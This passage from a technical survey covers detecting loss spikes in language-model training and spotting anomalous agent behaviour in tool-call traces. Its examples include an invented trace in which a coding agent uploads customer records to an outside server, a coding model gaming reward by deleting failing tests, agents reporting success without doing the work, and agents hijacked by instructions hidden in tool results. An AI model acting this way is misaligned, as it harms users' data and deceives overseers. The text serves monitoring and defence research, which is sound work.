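Here m(t) is the median loss over a trailing window that covers about 1% of the run, or 11,000 steps in a run of 1.1 million. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of the distances between each loss in the window and the rolling median at that loss's step. Using each step's own median keeps the curve's downward trend from counting as noise. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the data are bell-shaped. The team flags any step with a score above 5.

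Suppose the window holds nine losses: 0.88, 0.89, 0.91, 0.90, 0.92, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.90. The rolling median has been 0.90 throughout, and the median distance from it is 0.01. A new loss of 0.98 scores 0.08/0.0148, or 5.4, so the detector flags it. It doesn't flag a loss of 0.96, which scores 4.0.

The medians protect the score from earlier spikes. If the last of the nine losses had been 5.40, the median and the MAD would not change, and the new loss of 0.98 would still score 5.4. If the score used the mean and standard deviation instead, that one value would raise them to 1.40 and 1.41. The new loss would then score −0.3 and look normal.

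The probability of a score of 5 depends on how the data are distributed. In bell-shaped data, about one step in 3.5 million would score that high, so a run of 1.1 million steps would usually have none. The 7-billion-parameter run had 403 separate spikes in the history that led to the final model, so training losses evidently have many more extreme values than a bell curve predicts.

The score also flags only rises in loss. A sudden drop, which might mean that the run has started repeating data, produces a negative score and is not flagged. A rise that takes much longer than the window also goes mostly undetected, because the median rises with the loss.

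### When the spikes occurred

The K2 Team treats a spike as starting at the first step that scores above 5 and ending once the score has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row. When engineers go back to a checkpoint, the steps after it become a discarded branch, and the team counts spikes there separately. A rollback in the table means going back more than 250 steps, the usual distance between checkpoints. The figures come from *K2-Horizon*.

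| Run | Steps | Spikes in the final history | Spikes on discarded branches | Share of all spikes in the first 40% of the run | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 0.6 million | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 |
| 3.7B | 1.1 million | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 |
| 7B | 1.1 million | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 |
| 32B | 1.1 million | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 |
| 36B | 1.1 million | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 0.21 million | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 |
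| 375B, phase 2 | 0.24 million | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 |

The 7B run's spikes were spread close to evenly, since an even spread would put 40% of them in the first 40% of the run. In *K2-V2*, by contrast, the vast majority fell in that early part. The K2 Team hypothesizes that a constant peak learning rate lets spikes continue, while a falling one suppresses them. The 0.9B run is consistent with this, since its learning rate fell and 91% of its spikes came early. But the 0.9B model also had a smaller vocabulary and much less training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate.

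The number of spikes is a poor measure of how much trouble a run had. The 3.7B run had more than twice as many spikes as the 32B run but needed only one rollback, while the 32B run needed 13. Half of the flagship's spikes in the final history of phase 1 lasted four steps or fewer, although the median spike peaked at a score of about 17 and the largest at about 950. The 184 spikes on its discarded branches overstate the number of separate problems, because a spike is counted again each time the run replays the same steps.

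Rollbacks waste a lot of compute. The flagship's largest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens. The largest in the 7B run discarded 22,124 steps, or 2% of the run.

The gradient norm is an obvious candidate for an early warning of spikes. The K2 Team tested it on the flagship by modelling the chance that a spike begins at each step, allowing for recent spikes and restarts. When the logarithm of the gradient norm in the last ten steps was one standard deviation higher, the odds that a spike would begin were 1.9 times as high in phase 1 and 1.8 times as high in phase 2. Elevations between 11 and 100 steps earlier had no measurable additional effect.

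Even the ten-step signal would be a weak alarm. Phase 1 had 267 spikes, or at most about one per 790 steps. An elevation of two standard deviations would multiply the odds of a spike by about 3.6, to roughly one in 220, so nearly every alarm at that threshold would be false. The K2 Team also doesn't regard the signal as an independent warning, because the rise may already be part of the spike.

### Narrow and wide spikes

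A high score at one step does not indicate how long the loss will stay high. The phase 1 loss of 1.07 scored about 15 but lasted a single step, and training continued unaffected. Another spike began at step 84,114 and raised the loss from about 0.9 to 5.4. The loss stayed above 2 for 151 steps and had not returned to normal by step 84,547. The run then resumed from step 82,001, and the loss did not spike on the second attempt.

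*K2-V2* recommends responding to the width of a spike as well as its height, because wide spikes sometimes made the model worse at other tasks. The team's monitor restarts a run only if two conditions hold over a window of recent steps:

- The lowest loss in the window is above one limit, so the loss has not returned to normal even briefly.
- The highest loss in the window is above a second, higher limit, so the problem is severe.

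For the flagship, the window was 10 steps and the limits were 0.97 and 1.2. The one-step spike at 1.07 meets neither condition. The monitor also had a looser test that only notified engineers, with a window of 5 steps and limits of 0.95 and 0.99.

These limits are fixed loss values, so unlike the z-score they don't adjust when the loss range changes, and the K2 Team acknowledges that engineers then have to reset them. In the last 1,000 steps of phase 2 the loss averaged 0.98. With unchanged limits, many ordinary steps would have been above 0.97, so detection would have depended almost entirely on the second condition, and the looser test would probably have sent notifications constantly. These reports use the z-score to analyse finished runs. They score even discarded branches against the median and MAD of the final history, which doesn't exist yet when the branch is running.

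Going back one checkpoint doesn't always stop a loss spike from recurring. Near step 199,555 of phase 1, the flagship's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the run resumed from step 199,500. Six of the next ten attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked there or within a few steps. A rollback to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but the loss soon spiked again at later steps. The run then resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 let it continue. The K2 Team deliberately set no limit on the monitor's repeated restarts, so that engineers could tell from repeated failures at one step which checkpoint to distrust.

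### Flagging a gradient and correcting it

Besides rolling back a run to undo damage, engineers can act on an abnormal gradient before the optimiser uses it. Most training software already does a simple version of this, called clipping, which scales the whole gradient down to a fixed norm, often 1, whenever it exceeds that limit. Clipping took effect on about 1.5% of the flagship's steps in phase 1 and 0.5% in phase 2, but the flagship still had frequent spikes.

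In *SPAM*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) count a weight's gradient as a spike when its size at one step is more than 50 times its average size over all recorded steps. In the first 1,000 training steps of models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, spikes appeared in every type of layer and coincided with small bumps in the loss that are easy to overlook. Some gradients were up to 1,000 times their typical size. If that happens to a weight once in 1,000 steps, the spike is only about 500 times the average, because it doubles that average.

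Huang and colleagues tested whether these spikes do harm by setting the flagged gradients to zero in a 60-million-parameter model. The final model predicted text better, so the flagged values were harmful, at least in that model.

The damage lasts because of how Adam works. Adam is the optimiser that most language models use, usually in a variant called AdamW. For each weight it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient:

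- new m = 0.9 × old m + 0.1 × gradient
- new v = 0.999 × old v + 0.001 × gradient²
- change in the weight = −learning rate × m / √v

A single huge gradient enters both averages. Its effect on m halves in about 7 steps, but its effect on v takes about 690 steps to halve. During that time √v is too large, so the weight moves less than it should.

The ratio of 50 requires the whole gradient history, which would take far too much memory in a real run. The optimiser that Huang and colleagues propose therefore flags a gradient if its square is more than 5,000 times v, which means the gradient is more than about 71 times its recent typical size. The optimiser reduces a flagged gradient to that limit and keeps its sign. It also resets m and v to zero every 500 steps, whether or not it has flagged anything.

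The table gives perplexity on held-out text, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better.

| Optimiser | 60 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 34.09 | 16.13 |
| Adam with ordinary clipping | 33.33 | 15.22 |
| SPAM | 30.46 | 14.66 |

At 1 billion parameters, ordinary clipping gives about 60% of the improvement that SPAM does. Some of the rest probably comes from the scheduled resets, which involve no anomaly detection.

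Kumar and colleagues apply a z-score to the norm of the whole gradient. They keep a moving average μ of the norm and a moving standard deviation σ, in which each new step has a weight of 3%. A norm more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average counts as a spike, and the method replaces it with:

new norm = μ + (2.5² / z) × σ

The method brings the norm closer to the average for more extreme spikes. In the earlier example, the average is 0.2 and the new norm is 0.9. If σ is 0.05, then z is 14, and the method cuts the norm to 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.05, or about 0.22. Clipping at 1 would have left it at 0.9. The method then updates the averages with the corrected 0.22, because using 0.9 would make the next spike harder to detect and skipping the step would gradually bias the average downwards.

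Kumar and colleagues tested this on a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens. These results are for a learning rate of 0.001. AutoClip, an earlier method, sets the limit at a percentile of all past gradient norms.

| Method | Loss spikes | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 12 | 2.90 |
| Fixed limit of 1 | 6 | 2.33 |
| AutoClip | 0 | 2.20 |
| ZClip | 0 | 2.18 |

An adaptive limit clearly helped, but the two adaptive methods worked about equally well. The advantage over a fixed limit depended on how unstable the run was. At a learning rate of 0.003, the model failed to train with fixed clipping but did well with ZClip. At 0.0001, the training losses were identical. At 0.005, both failed because the gradient norm stayed high and the software was clipping continuously.

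A threshold of 2.5 is lower than the K2 Team's 5. If the norms were normally distributed, it would flag about one ordinary step in 160. These false alarms do little harm because the correction for a score just above 2.5 is tiny, whereas each unnecessary rollback wastes at least a few hundred steps.

ZClip works even though the K2 Team found that gradient norms give little warning, because it changes the abnormal gradient in the same step, before the weights move. It is unclear whether that would have prevented the flagship's spikes, since Kumar and colleagues tested only models of about 1 billion parameters and left models of 7 to 70 billion for later. Anyone who uses such a method should log the norm before correction, as the K2 Team does, because the corrected values will look normal even when the run is unstable.

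### Why spikes happen

*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces many spikes to the slow average v. It starts with a very simple problem, minimising θ²/2 for a single weight θ. Ordinary gradient descent multiplies θ by (1 − learning rate) at each step. θ shrinks towards zero if the learning rate is below 2, but if it is above 2, each step overshoots zero and leaves θ further away than before.

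In Adam, the learning rate divided by √v plays the same role. When training goes well, the gradients shrink, v falls and the effective learning rate rises. The running average m raises the limit on this ratio from 2 to 2 × 1.9/0.1, or 38. In the experiments, the loss began to spike when the ratio reached about 38, whichever learning rate the researchers chose. The curvature of θ²/2 is the same everywhere, so the shape of the loss surface can't explain these spikes.

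Adam takes smaller steps as v rises, but v rises only when the squared gradient is larger than v. If √v is 0.01 and the gradient has fallen to 0.001, the gradient can grow tenfold before v stops falling. The steps keep getting bigger until then, and the loss spikes. Replacing 0.999 in the formula for v with a smaller number makes v respond faster, which reduced the number of spikes in a language model with 187 million parameters.

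Bai and colleagues also propose a predictor that measures how sharply the loss curves in the direction of the gradient, after Adam's rescaling. The raw measurement was noisy in a 10-million-parameter language model, so they required it to exceed its limit at three consecutive steps. This version matched all seven spikes, but it confirms a spike slightly late because the three steps include the one after the step being scored. The predictor also takes a great deal of computation for models much larger than 200 million parameters.

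In the 187-million-parameter model, the gradients in some layers became unusually small before a spike. This might help explain the K2 Team's result. The team tested whether a high norm of the whole gradient predicts spikes, and small gradients in a few layers would barely change that norm.

A second cause leads to slower failures, which Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) call time-bomb spikes in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*. These runs look healthy for most of training, then get steadily worse without recovering. In one comparison, two models with 404 million parameters had almost the same loss curve for most of the run before the one with the higher learning rate failed.

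The problem begins in a model's last layer, which gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Adam tends to make all the logits drift in the same direction. With exact arithmetic, adding the same amount to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged, but most training software uses BF16, a 16-bit number format that becomes coarser as numbers grow. Logits of 2.0 and 2.4 are distinct in BF16. After a drift of 200 they should be 202.0 and 202.4, but BF16 can represent only whole numbers in that range, so both become 202 and the two tokens get the same probability.

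Chen and colleagues varied the precision of the last layer in models with 28 million parameters. The least precise version failed first, the standard mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers failed later, and the full 32-bit version stayed stable over the period they tested. They also measured the rounding error by calculating the same logits in both formats and comparing them. This error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. It is a more specific warning sign than the size of the logits, because the logits also grew in the stable 32-bit runs and a detector that monitored their size would have flagged those healthy runs too.

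Chen and colleagues used unusually high learning rates to produce failures in such small models, and they acknowledge that the results may not fully carry over to natural spikes in larger ones. Their runs spiked even with 0.95 in place of 0.999 in the formula for v, so a faster-responding v doesn't prevent every kind of spike.

They also tested whether bad data cause the faster, temporary spikes. Skipping the batches that set off a spike only delayed the next one by a few steps. This suggests that the spikes depend on the state of the weights or the optimiser as well as the data, though engineers sometimes remove such batches as if they were faulty. The result also fits what happened in the flagship's training near step 199,500, where going back one checkpoint kept failing but going back 3,500 steps worked.

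### What the loss curve misses

A model can change abruptly without any spike in its loss. During a later stage of training for the 3.7B model in *K2-Horizon*, its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by about 28 percentage points, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell by about 15. The loss showed nothing unusual, and both scores had recovered by the next evaluation. The cause is unknown. Such a drop doesn't always mean the model has lost an ability, because a change in how it formats answers can cause the grading software to score them incorrectly. The K2 Team gives this as one reason for unstable mathematics scores in *K2-V2*.

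In reinforcement learning, the reward curve looks better when a model finds a way to collect reward without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. Suppose a coding model learns to delete failing tests, and its success rate rises from 40% to 90% within 100 steps. A detector that flags only sudden falls in reward would miss this, and one that also flags sudden rises would flag real improvements too. A second measurement, such as the success rate on hidden tests that the model can't change, would help to tell the two apart. If that rate stays at 40%, the gap between the two rates is the anomaly.

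Hardware faults often leave clearer evidence in a job's logs than in its loss. The K2 Team expects them at the scale of its runs, and its software automatically restarts a job after a failure. A count of restarts is therefore a poor measure of instability. The flagship had 30 restarts in its later training stages but 12 loss spikes, and the K2 Team's figures don't separate restarts after a hardware fault from those after a spike.

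Log lines are text, so a detector needs to turn them into numbers. A common way is to replace the variable parts with a placeholder. "GPU 3 on node 117 reported 2 memory errors" and "GPU 6 on node 41 reported 9 memory errors" then share the template "GPU * on node * reported * memory errors". The detector uses the number of times each template appears in ten minutes as a feature. Some of the discarded details, such as the node number, are worth keeping as separate features, because 40 errors on one machine suggest a broken part, while one error on each of 40 machines suggests a fault in something they share.

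The tree-based detectors described earlier would be better suited to hundreds of template counts than to a loss curve. The K2 Team, Kumar and colleagues and Huang and colleagues all rely on averages, medians and thresholds, and none of them compares these with a tree-based detector. The simpler methods are a good choice for a single metric such as loss, because an isolation forest built on the first half of a run would score healthy progress as anomalous. Most later losses would be lower than nearly everything in its reference data. Subtracting the rolling median and dividing by the MAD would fix this, but that already gives the z-score, so a forest would add little. A forest could be more useful for detecting unusual combinations, such as a normal loss with a slightly high gradient norm and a slightly low processing speed. Testing this would require runs in which engineers had recorded the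 cause of each fault, because a rollback shows only that someone, or the monitor, triggered it.

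## Unusual agent behaviour in logs and traces

Log lines from a training job can be summarised fairly well by counting how often each message template appears. An agent's trace is harder to summarise because it combines numbers, free text and the order of events, and every way of turning it into features loses some of that information.

### One trace, three representations

Suppose the billing company's coding agent makes six tool calls while fixing a failing test. The values are invented.

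| Step | Tool | Argument | Result | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read file | The failing test | 40 lines of code | 0.1 |
| 2 | Run tests | Billing tests | 1 failed | 12 |
| 3 | Read file | customers.csv | 4,000 customer records | 0.2 |
| 4 | Shell | Upload customers.csv to an outside server | Done | 3 |
| 5 | Edit file | The invoice code | Saved | 0.1 |
| 6 | Run tests | Billing tests | All passed | 12 |

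The simplest representation of a session is a row of counts and timings: six calls, two reads, two test runs, one edit, one shell command, no errors and 27.4 seconds. Every session gives a row with the same columns, as isolation forests and half-space trees require. A session with a harmless shell command would give almost the same row.

The second representation uses a sentence encoder, a small language model that turns text into a vector called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. A common encoder outputs 384 numbers, so encoding each call's argument and result separately gives 768 numbers per call and 4,608 for this trace. The upload's embeddings could now be far from those of ordinary shell commands. Longer sessions produce more vectors, so a detector has to score each call separately or combine the vectors, for instance by averaging them.

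The third representation keeps the tool calls in order. Its simplest form is the sequence of tool names: read, test, read, shell, edit, test. A graph adds links between calls. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) links each call to the next and adds a data-flow link when the start of one call's result reappears in a later call's arguments. The data-flow rule could catch an agent that reads a password and then emails it. It would miss the upload, because the command names the file without repeating its contents. It also skips results longer than 1,000 characters.

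The next table shows whether each representation can express a given anomaly at all. A detector might still miss it.

| What the agent does | Counts and timings | Text embeddings | Sequence of tool names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads the customer records | No, if one shell command is normal | Yes | Only if a shell command is rare at that point |
| Runs the tests 40 times | Yes | Weakly, since each call looks normal | Yes |
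| Edits the code after the last test run | No | Not if averaged | Yes |
| Writes a price with one wrong digit | No | Barely, since the text hardly changes | No |
| Reports success without editing anything | Weakly, as one call fewer | Only if the report itself is unusual | Only if an edit nearly always follows a failed test |

### What averaging does to one odd step

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tested the easiest way of combining embeddings, which is to average them across all the steps in a run, and gave the result to three standard detectors. The best was a variational autoencoder, a variant of the autoencoder described earlier, with an F1 score of 0.69. Isolation forest had an F1 of 0.53, with a precision of 0.43 and a recall of 0.70.

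Those figures are worse than they look because 836 of the 1,836 test runs (45.5%) were anomalous. Flagging runs at random would give a precision of about 0.46, and flagging every run would give an F1 of 0.63.

Advani blames the averaging, which can dilute one odd step just as it can dilute a few odd tokens in a prompt. If one of 20 steps is 6 standard deviations from normal in some direction, the average moves by only 0.3 of a single step's standard deviation. If the steps are independent, the average itself has a standard deviation of about 0.22 on that scale, so the run ends up about 1.3 standard deviations from normal. Roughly 9% of normal runs would be at least that far out in the same direction. In practice, the steps of a run share a subject, so averages vary more than this and the odd step is even harder to see.

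But averaging can't be the whole explanation. The variational autoencoder also used averages, and its precision was 0.86, although it may have had a different sentence encoder.

Trajectory Guard is a recurrent network, which reads the steps in order and updates a running summary. (Zavrak's comparison table wrongly lists it as rule-based.) It trains on 5,752 good runs, learning to rebuild the steps from the summary and to place the summary closer to the run's own task than to other tasks. It therefore penalises both a jumbled plan and a sensible plan for the wrong task. Its F1 was 0.92. On a validation set, a version with only the rebuilding scored 0.75, and one with only the task matching scored 0.82.

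GPT-5 created all 836 anomalies by inserting one to three wrong steps into good runs. The anomalous runs are therefore longer than the originals, but Advani's comparison doesn't include a detector that uses only length. He also reports recalls of 0.86 and 0.92 on two outside collections of failures. Neither collection contains normal runs, so a detector that flagged every run would have had a recall of 1.

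### Metadata and content

Zavrak compared representations more directly, using tool calls made through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker changed the arguments of tool calls, their results or both. All the main detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of normal and attacked sessions.

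A graph neural network (a network that passes information along a graph's links) had an AUROC of 0.640 when given only each call's tool name, a number computed from the arguments and the length of the result. With text embeddings instead of this metadata, its AUROC rose to 0.917.

Two simpler models, the tree-based classifiers XGBoost and random forest, did better still, scoring 0.975 and 0.974. Zavrak gave them the average and the maximum of each embedding coordinate over a session. Their trees use labels to choose splits, unlike the random trees of an isolation forest. The graph added little, since a network without it scored 0.896.

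The tasks differ a lot, so this doesn't necessarily contradict Advani's result. A classifier trained on labels can learn which of the 1,536 pooled numbers matter, and taking maximums preserves some extreme values that averaging would hide. About 82% of the attacks also changed both arguments and results, so they probably left more evidence than one inserted step does. Zavrak didn't test an isolation forest, so we can't tell from the 0.975 how well one would work.

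The 0.640 result does not establish whether counts and timings are useful, because the metadata included no durations or error counts, and the attacks mostly changed what the calls contained without changing which tools the agent used.

Attacks that changed only the arguments were the hardest to detect. The graph network detected 37% of them, compared with 82% of those that changed only results and 87% of those that changed both. The test included only 57 argument-only attacks, but the low rate is plausible because replacing one file path with another barely changes the embedding.

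Every attacked session in the dataset also came from one model, GLM-4-Flash, while the normal sessions came from eight, so a classifier that reads text could partly be recognising how GLM-4-Flash writes. Zavrak checked that metadata don't identify the model but couldn't rule this out for embeddings. On ATBench, a second dataset with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, XGBoost and random forest scored only 0.758 and 0.784.

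### When training and test sessions share tasks

RAS-Eval has thousands of sessions but only 80 tasks, so a random split puts nearly every task in both the training and the test data. If most training sessions for one calendar task were attacks, a classifier could learn to treat that combination of calendar tools as a sign of an attack. It would then label that task's test sessions correctly without having learned anything about attacks.

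Zavrak measured the effect by testing the same kind of network on a random split and on tasks absent from the training data.

| Features | AUROC on unseen tasks | AUROC on a random split |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| Text embeddings | 0.891 | 0.992 |

The random split inflated the metadata result by 26 percentage points and the text result by 10. A team that tested only on the random split would think its metadata detector was nearly as good as a text-based one.

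The size of the effect depends on how closely the tools identify the task. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) found no such drop on AgentDrift, a benchmark where all tasks in a domain share one set of tools. A classifier using only tool counts scored 0.777 on the standard split and 0.788 on unseen tasks.

An anomaly detector trained only on normal sessions can't learn which tasks attackers chose. But testing it only on tasks that also appear in its training data can make it look better than it is, because the test doesn't measure how many false alarms new tasks would cause.

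### Counts and timings on silent failures

Counts and timings performed much better on a different problem, detecting silent failures, in which a run goes wrong without producing a noticeable error message. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) collected traces from two multi-agent systems, one that answers questions about the stock market and one that does research and writing. They extracted 16 features from each trace, including token counts, durations, numbers of steps and the similarity between prompts.

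The table gives accuracy, the share of traces that each detector classified correctly. SVDD (support vector data description) draws a tight boundary around normal data. K-means groups traces into clusters, and the researchers flagged small or sparse clusters.

| Detector | Training data | Stock market | Research and writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Labelled normal and anomalous traces | 98.0% | 94.8% |
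| SVDD | Normal traces | 96.5% | 89.6% |
| Isolation forest | Normal traces | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| K-means | Unlabelled traces | 85.3% | 83.0% |

More than 60% of the traces in each dataset are anomalous, so flagging every trace would give an accuracy above 60%. Flagging small clusters is also an odd rule when anomalies are the majority. The researchers used a validation set to choose each method's settings, so even the K-means result may depend partly on labels.

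The detectors also differ widely in false alarms, which the accuracy figures don't show. The stock market test set had 438 anomalous traces and, judging from the reported scores, 271 normal ones. (The paper gives the full dataset as 4,275 traces, but its class counts add up to 4,725, which fits the scores.) The precision and recall figures imply that XGBoost wrongly flagged one normal trace, SVDD nine, and isolation forest 63, or 23% of the normal traces.

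The definition of an anomaly made the task easier. Pathak and colleagues labelled a trace anomalous if it contained an error, departed from the path an expert expected, or called any agent or tool more than once. A detector can identify the last condition almost directly by comparing the number of steps with the number of distinct steps. The most influential features were the numbers of steps, tools and agents. By this definition, every session in which the billing agent read two files would be anomalous.

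XGBoost missed 13 of the 438 anomalies, and SVDD missed the same 13 and three more. The missed traces tended to be short, with a wrong choice of tool or agent but no repetition or error. Their counts all resemble those of normal traces, so a detector using these features can't separate the two, whether or not it is trained with labels.

### Runs that succeed by a faulty process

An agent can also get the right result by taking bad steps. The billing agent might ignore a backup error, edit the file anyway and pass every test. In *OpenClawBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They collected 31,264 runs by agents built on six models, using tool-use tasks that software can check automatically.

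Of the 31,135 runs that passed the check, 2,904, or 9.3%, had a label marking the process as faulty. The labels cover five kinds of fault:

- continuing despite signs that the task is beyond the agent's capabilities
- writing something before resolving an ambiguity
- committing to a conclusion on weak evidence
- writing to an outside system too early
- ignoring errors while taking riskier actions

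A language model produced these labels. To check a later version of them, two people independently labelled 300 runs, and the model's labels matched the final human verdict on 93.3%. Labelling every run normal would have matched almost as often, on 91.7%, because the people judged 275 of the 300 runs normal. A second check of 140 runs, chosen to include more faults, is more convincing, with the labels matching the human consensus on 128. The people found faults in 8.3% of the first 300 runs, close to the overall 9.3%.

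Liu and colleagues also report that 93% of successful runs with high-risk signals, such as failed actions and unresolved uncertainty, were faulty. This evidence is weaker because the same signals guided the labelling.

The main detectors are language models that read the whole trace. GPT-5.4 and a fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter Gemma model both caught 81% of the labelled faults, but GPT-5.4 flagged 42% of all runs and Gemma 18%. Gemma had trained on labels from the same source as the test labels. When GPT-5.4 received a guide to the five faults, its F1 against the human labels rose from 0.286 to 0.557. Much of its error therefore came from lacking a clear definition of a fault. An anomaly detector would have the same problem, since it would classify frequent faults as normal.

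### Scoring each step against successful runs

Step-level detectors avoid the averaging problem by giving every step its own anomaly score. Some need a lot of preparation. Zavrak describes TrajAD as a language model fine-tuned on labelled runs to verify each new one, and TraceAegis as a system that checks each trace against labelled templates of normal execution, which it needs for every scenario.

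Successful runs are easier to collect. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, had only 103 of them, used most for training and kept the rest for validation. Their detector, OAT (One-class Agent Tracing), looks for the steps that caused a failure in a run already known to have failed:

1. Average a language model's last-layer activations over the tokens of each step, then use PCA to reduce the result to 64 numbers.
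2. Draw a smooth curve X through the steps of a run.
3. Train a small network f on successful runs to follow the curve. Its internal state z starts from the user's request and changes according to dz = f(z) dX, so each movement of the curve updates the state.
4. Use z to reconstruct the vector for each step. The anomaly score is the squared distance between the real vector and the reconstruction.

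OAT flags either the three highest-scoring steps or every step that scores above a threshold, which about 20% of steps in successful runs would exceed. The table gives results on 88 failed runs, in which people had marked the steps that contributed to the failure.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random step | 0.284 | 0.246 | 0.255 | 0.529 |
| GPT-5 | 0.217 | 0.183 | 0.181 | 0.515 |
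| Isolation forest | 0.314 | 0.691 | 0.411 | 0.589 |
| OAT, three highest steps | 0.321 | 0.706 | 0.420 | 0.629 |
| OAT, threshold | 0.443 | 0.484 | 0.435 | 0.629 |

Yeh and colleagues emphasise a gain of 20 percentage points in F1 over prompted language models. But the gain over an isolation forest, which scored steps separately and ignored their order, is 2.4 points.

One random step is also too weak a baseline. Three random steps would have about the same precision (0.28) and up to three times the recall (0.74), so choosing OAT's three highest-scoring steps works only slightly better than choosing three at random. The threshold version is better evidence that the scores are informative, since nearly half of the steps it flagged had contributed to the failure.

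OAT had a higher AUROC, 0.758, on Who&When, a collection of failures from other agent systems in which each run has one marked step. GPT-5 scored 0.584. Before scoring, the researchers adjusted the new activations to have the same overall statistics as the training data. This needs no labels but does need a batch of runs from the new system. They didn't report results for an isolation forest on this dataset.

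OAT takes 7 to 16 milliseconds per run once the activations are available. Computing them separately takes about a second on two high-end GPUs. For Who&When, the activations came from a different model than the one that produced the runs, so a team without access to its agent's activations could also use another model's.

### Why omissions are hard to see

Scoring individual steps doesn't help much when the fault is a missing step. Suppose the billing agent reads the failing test, explains the likely cause and hands the task back without editing anything. Every step it took is normal, and there is no vector to score for the edit it didn't make.

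*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studies agent failures in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the right state, whatever the agent tells the customer. A failure is called an omission if the agent stops while success is still possible. To find omissions, Naagarajan and Streif replayed the failed runs and checked after each step whether the correct actions could still produce the right database. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) contained a step that made success impossible.

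Their detector reads the agent's final-layer activation just before each step. It compares coordinate i of the activation, h(i), with its mean μ(i) and standard deviation σ(i) in successful runs:

z = √(average over i of ((h(i) − μ(i)) / σ(i))²)

This resembles the Mahalanobis distance but ignores correlations between coordinates. The run's score is its highest z, so a single unusual step can raise it. The table shows AUROC on 660 runs, 64 of which succeeded.

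| Score | Both domains | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation distance | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Text embedding | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Language model as judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

Activations did best, but on the airline tasks they were barely better than step counts. Their advantage was clear on the shop tasks, where failed runs weren't consistently longer than successful ones. Removing the effect of transcript length lowered their AUROC across both domains from 0.787 to 0.679.

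Repetition was uncommon, even in failed runs. A detector that counts repeated tool calls and repeated transitions between tools gave a score above zero to only 27% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The judge, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, classified 99% of the runs as failures. Both failed and successful runs can end with a polite handover to a human, so the closing message doesn't show whether a run succeeded.

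The activation detector was only a little better than guessing on the hardest cases, which were failures without any tool error. Its AUROC for distinguishing 73 of these failures from 62 successes was 0.624, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.523 to 0.720. Naagarajan and Streif consider this the fairest summary of the detector's performance on failures that leave no visible sign.

The results for text also depended on which model simulated the customer. Text embeddings had an AUROC of 0.805 with GPT-4o in that role. When a local open model replaced GPT-4o and the agent's settings stayed the same, the AUROC for text embeddings fell to 0.547, while the AUROC for activations rose from 0.781 to 0.810. A text detector that works on simulated customers may therefore fail on real ones.

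Omissions also distort tests of step-level scoring. Annotators have to mark a step even if none made success impossible, and by convention in this dataset they mark the point where the agent gave up. A rule that always picks the last step was right on 88% of the failures in one set of airline runs and 96% in the shop runs, while the activation detector was right on 53% and 12%. The rule's accuracy fell to nearly chance on failures where replay had confirmed a decisive step, so its success came from the labelling convention. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best such rule. Yeh and colleagues compared OAT with a rule that always picks the first step, but not with one that always picks the last.

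### Rare attacks

Failures are far more common in many of these test sets than they would be in a working system. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test data. None of the evaluations varied that share.

They then tested several detectors of hijacked agents, meaning agents that follow instructions an attacker has hidden in a tool's result. The table applies the detectors' rates on AgentDrift to a hypothetical 1,000 sessions, 20 of them hijacked.

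| Detector | AUROC | Hijacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool counts and behaviour | 0.879 | 15 | 188 | 0.076 |
| Recurrent network reading the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 14 | 44 | 0.238 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 17 | 217 | 0.073 |
| Word frequencies | 0.999 | 15 | 0 | about 1 |

The first, second and fourth detectors were trained on labelled hijacks. AlignmentCheck is a prompt from Meta for having a language model check whether each action serves a goal the user didn't set. The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 still raised about 12 false alarms for every hijack it caught.

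Precision also depends on the kind of harmless session. AgentDrift includes some that are deliberately hard to distinguish from attacks. The first detector's precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if they all resembled attacks. A precision figure therefore means little unless researchers describe the normal data used to calculate it.

Naagarajan and Streif found that their activation detector also has low precision when failures are rare. At a threshold that flags 10% of good runs, its precision would be 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% did. They suggest using the detector's scores to decide which runs people review first.

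### Unseen tools

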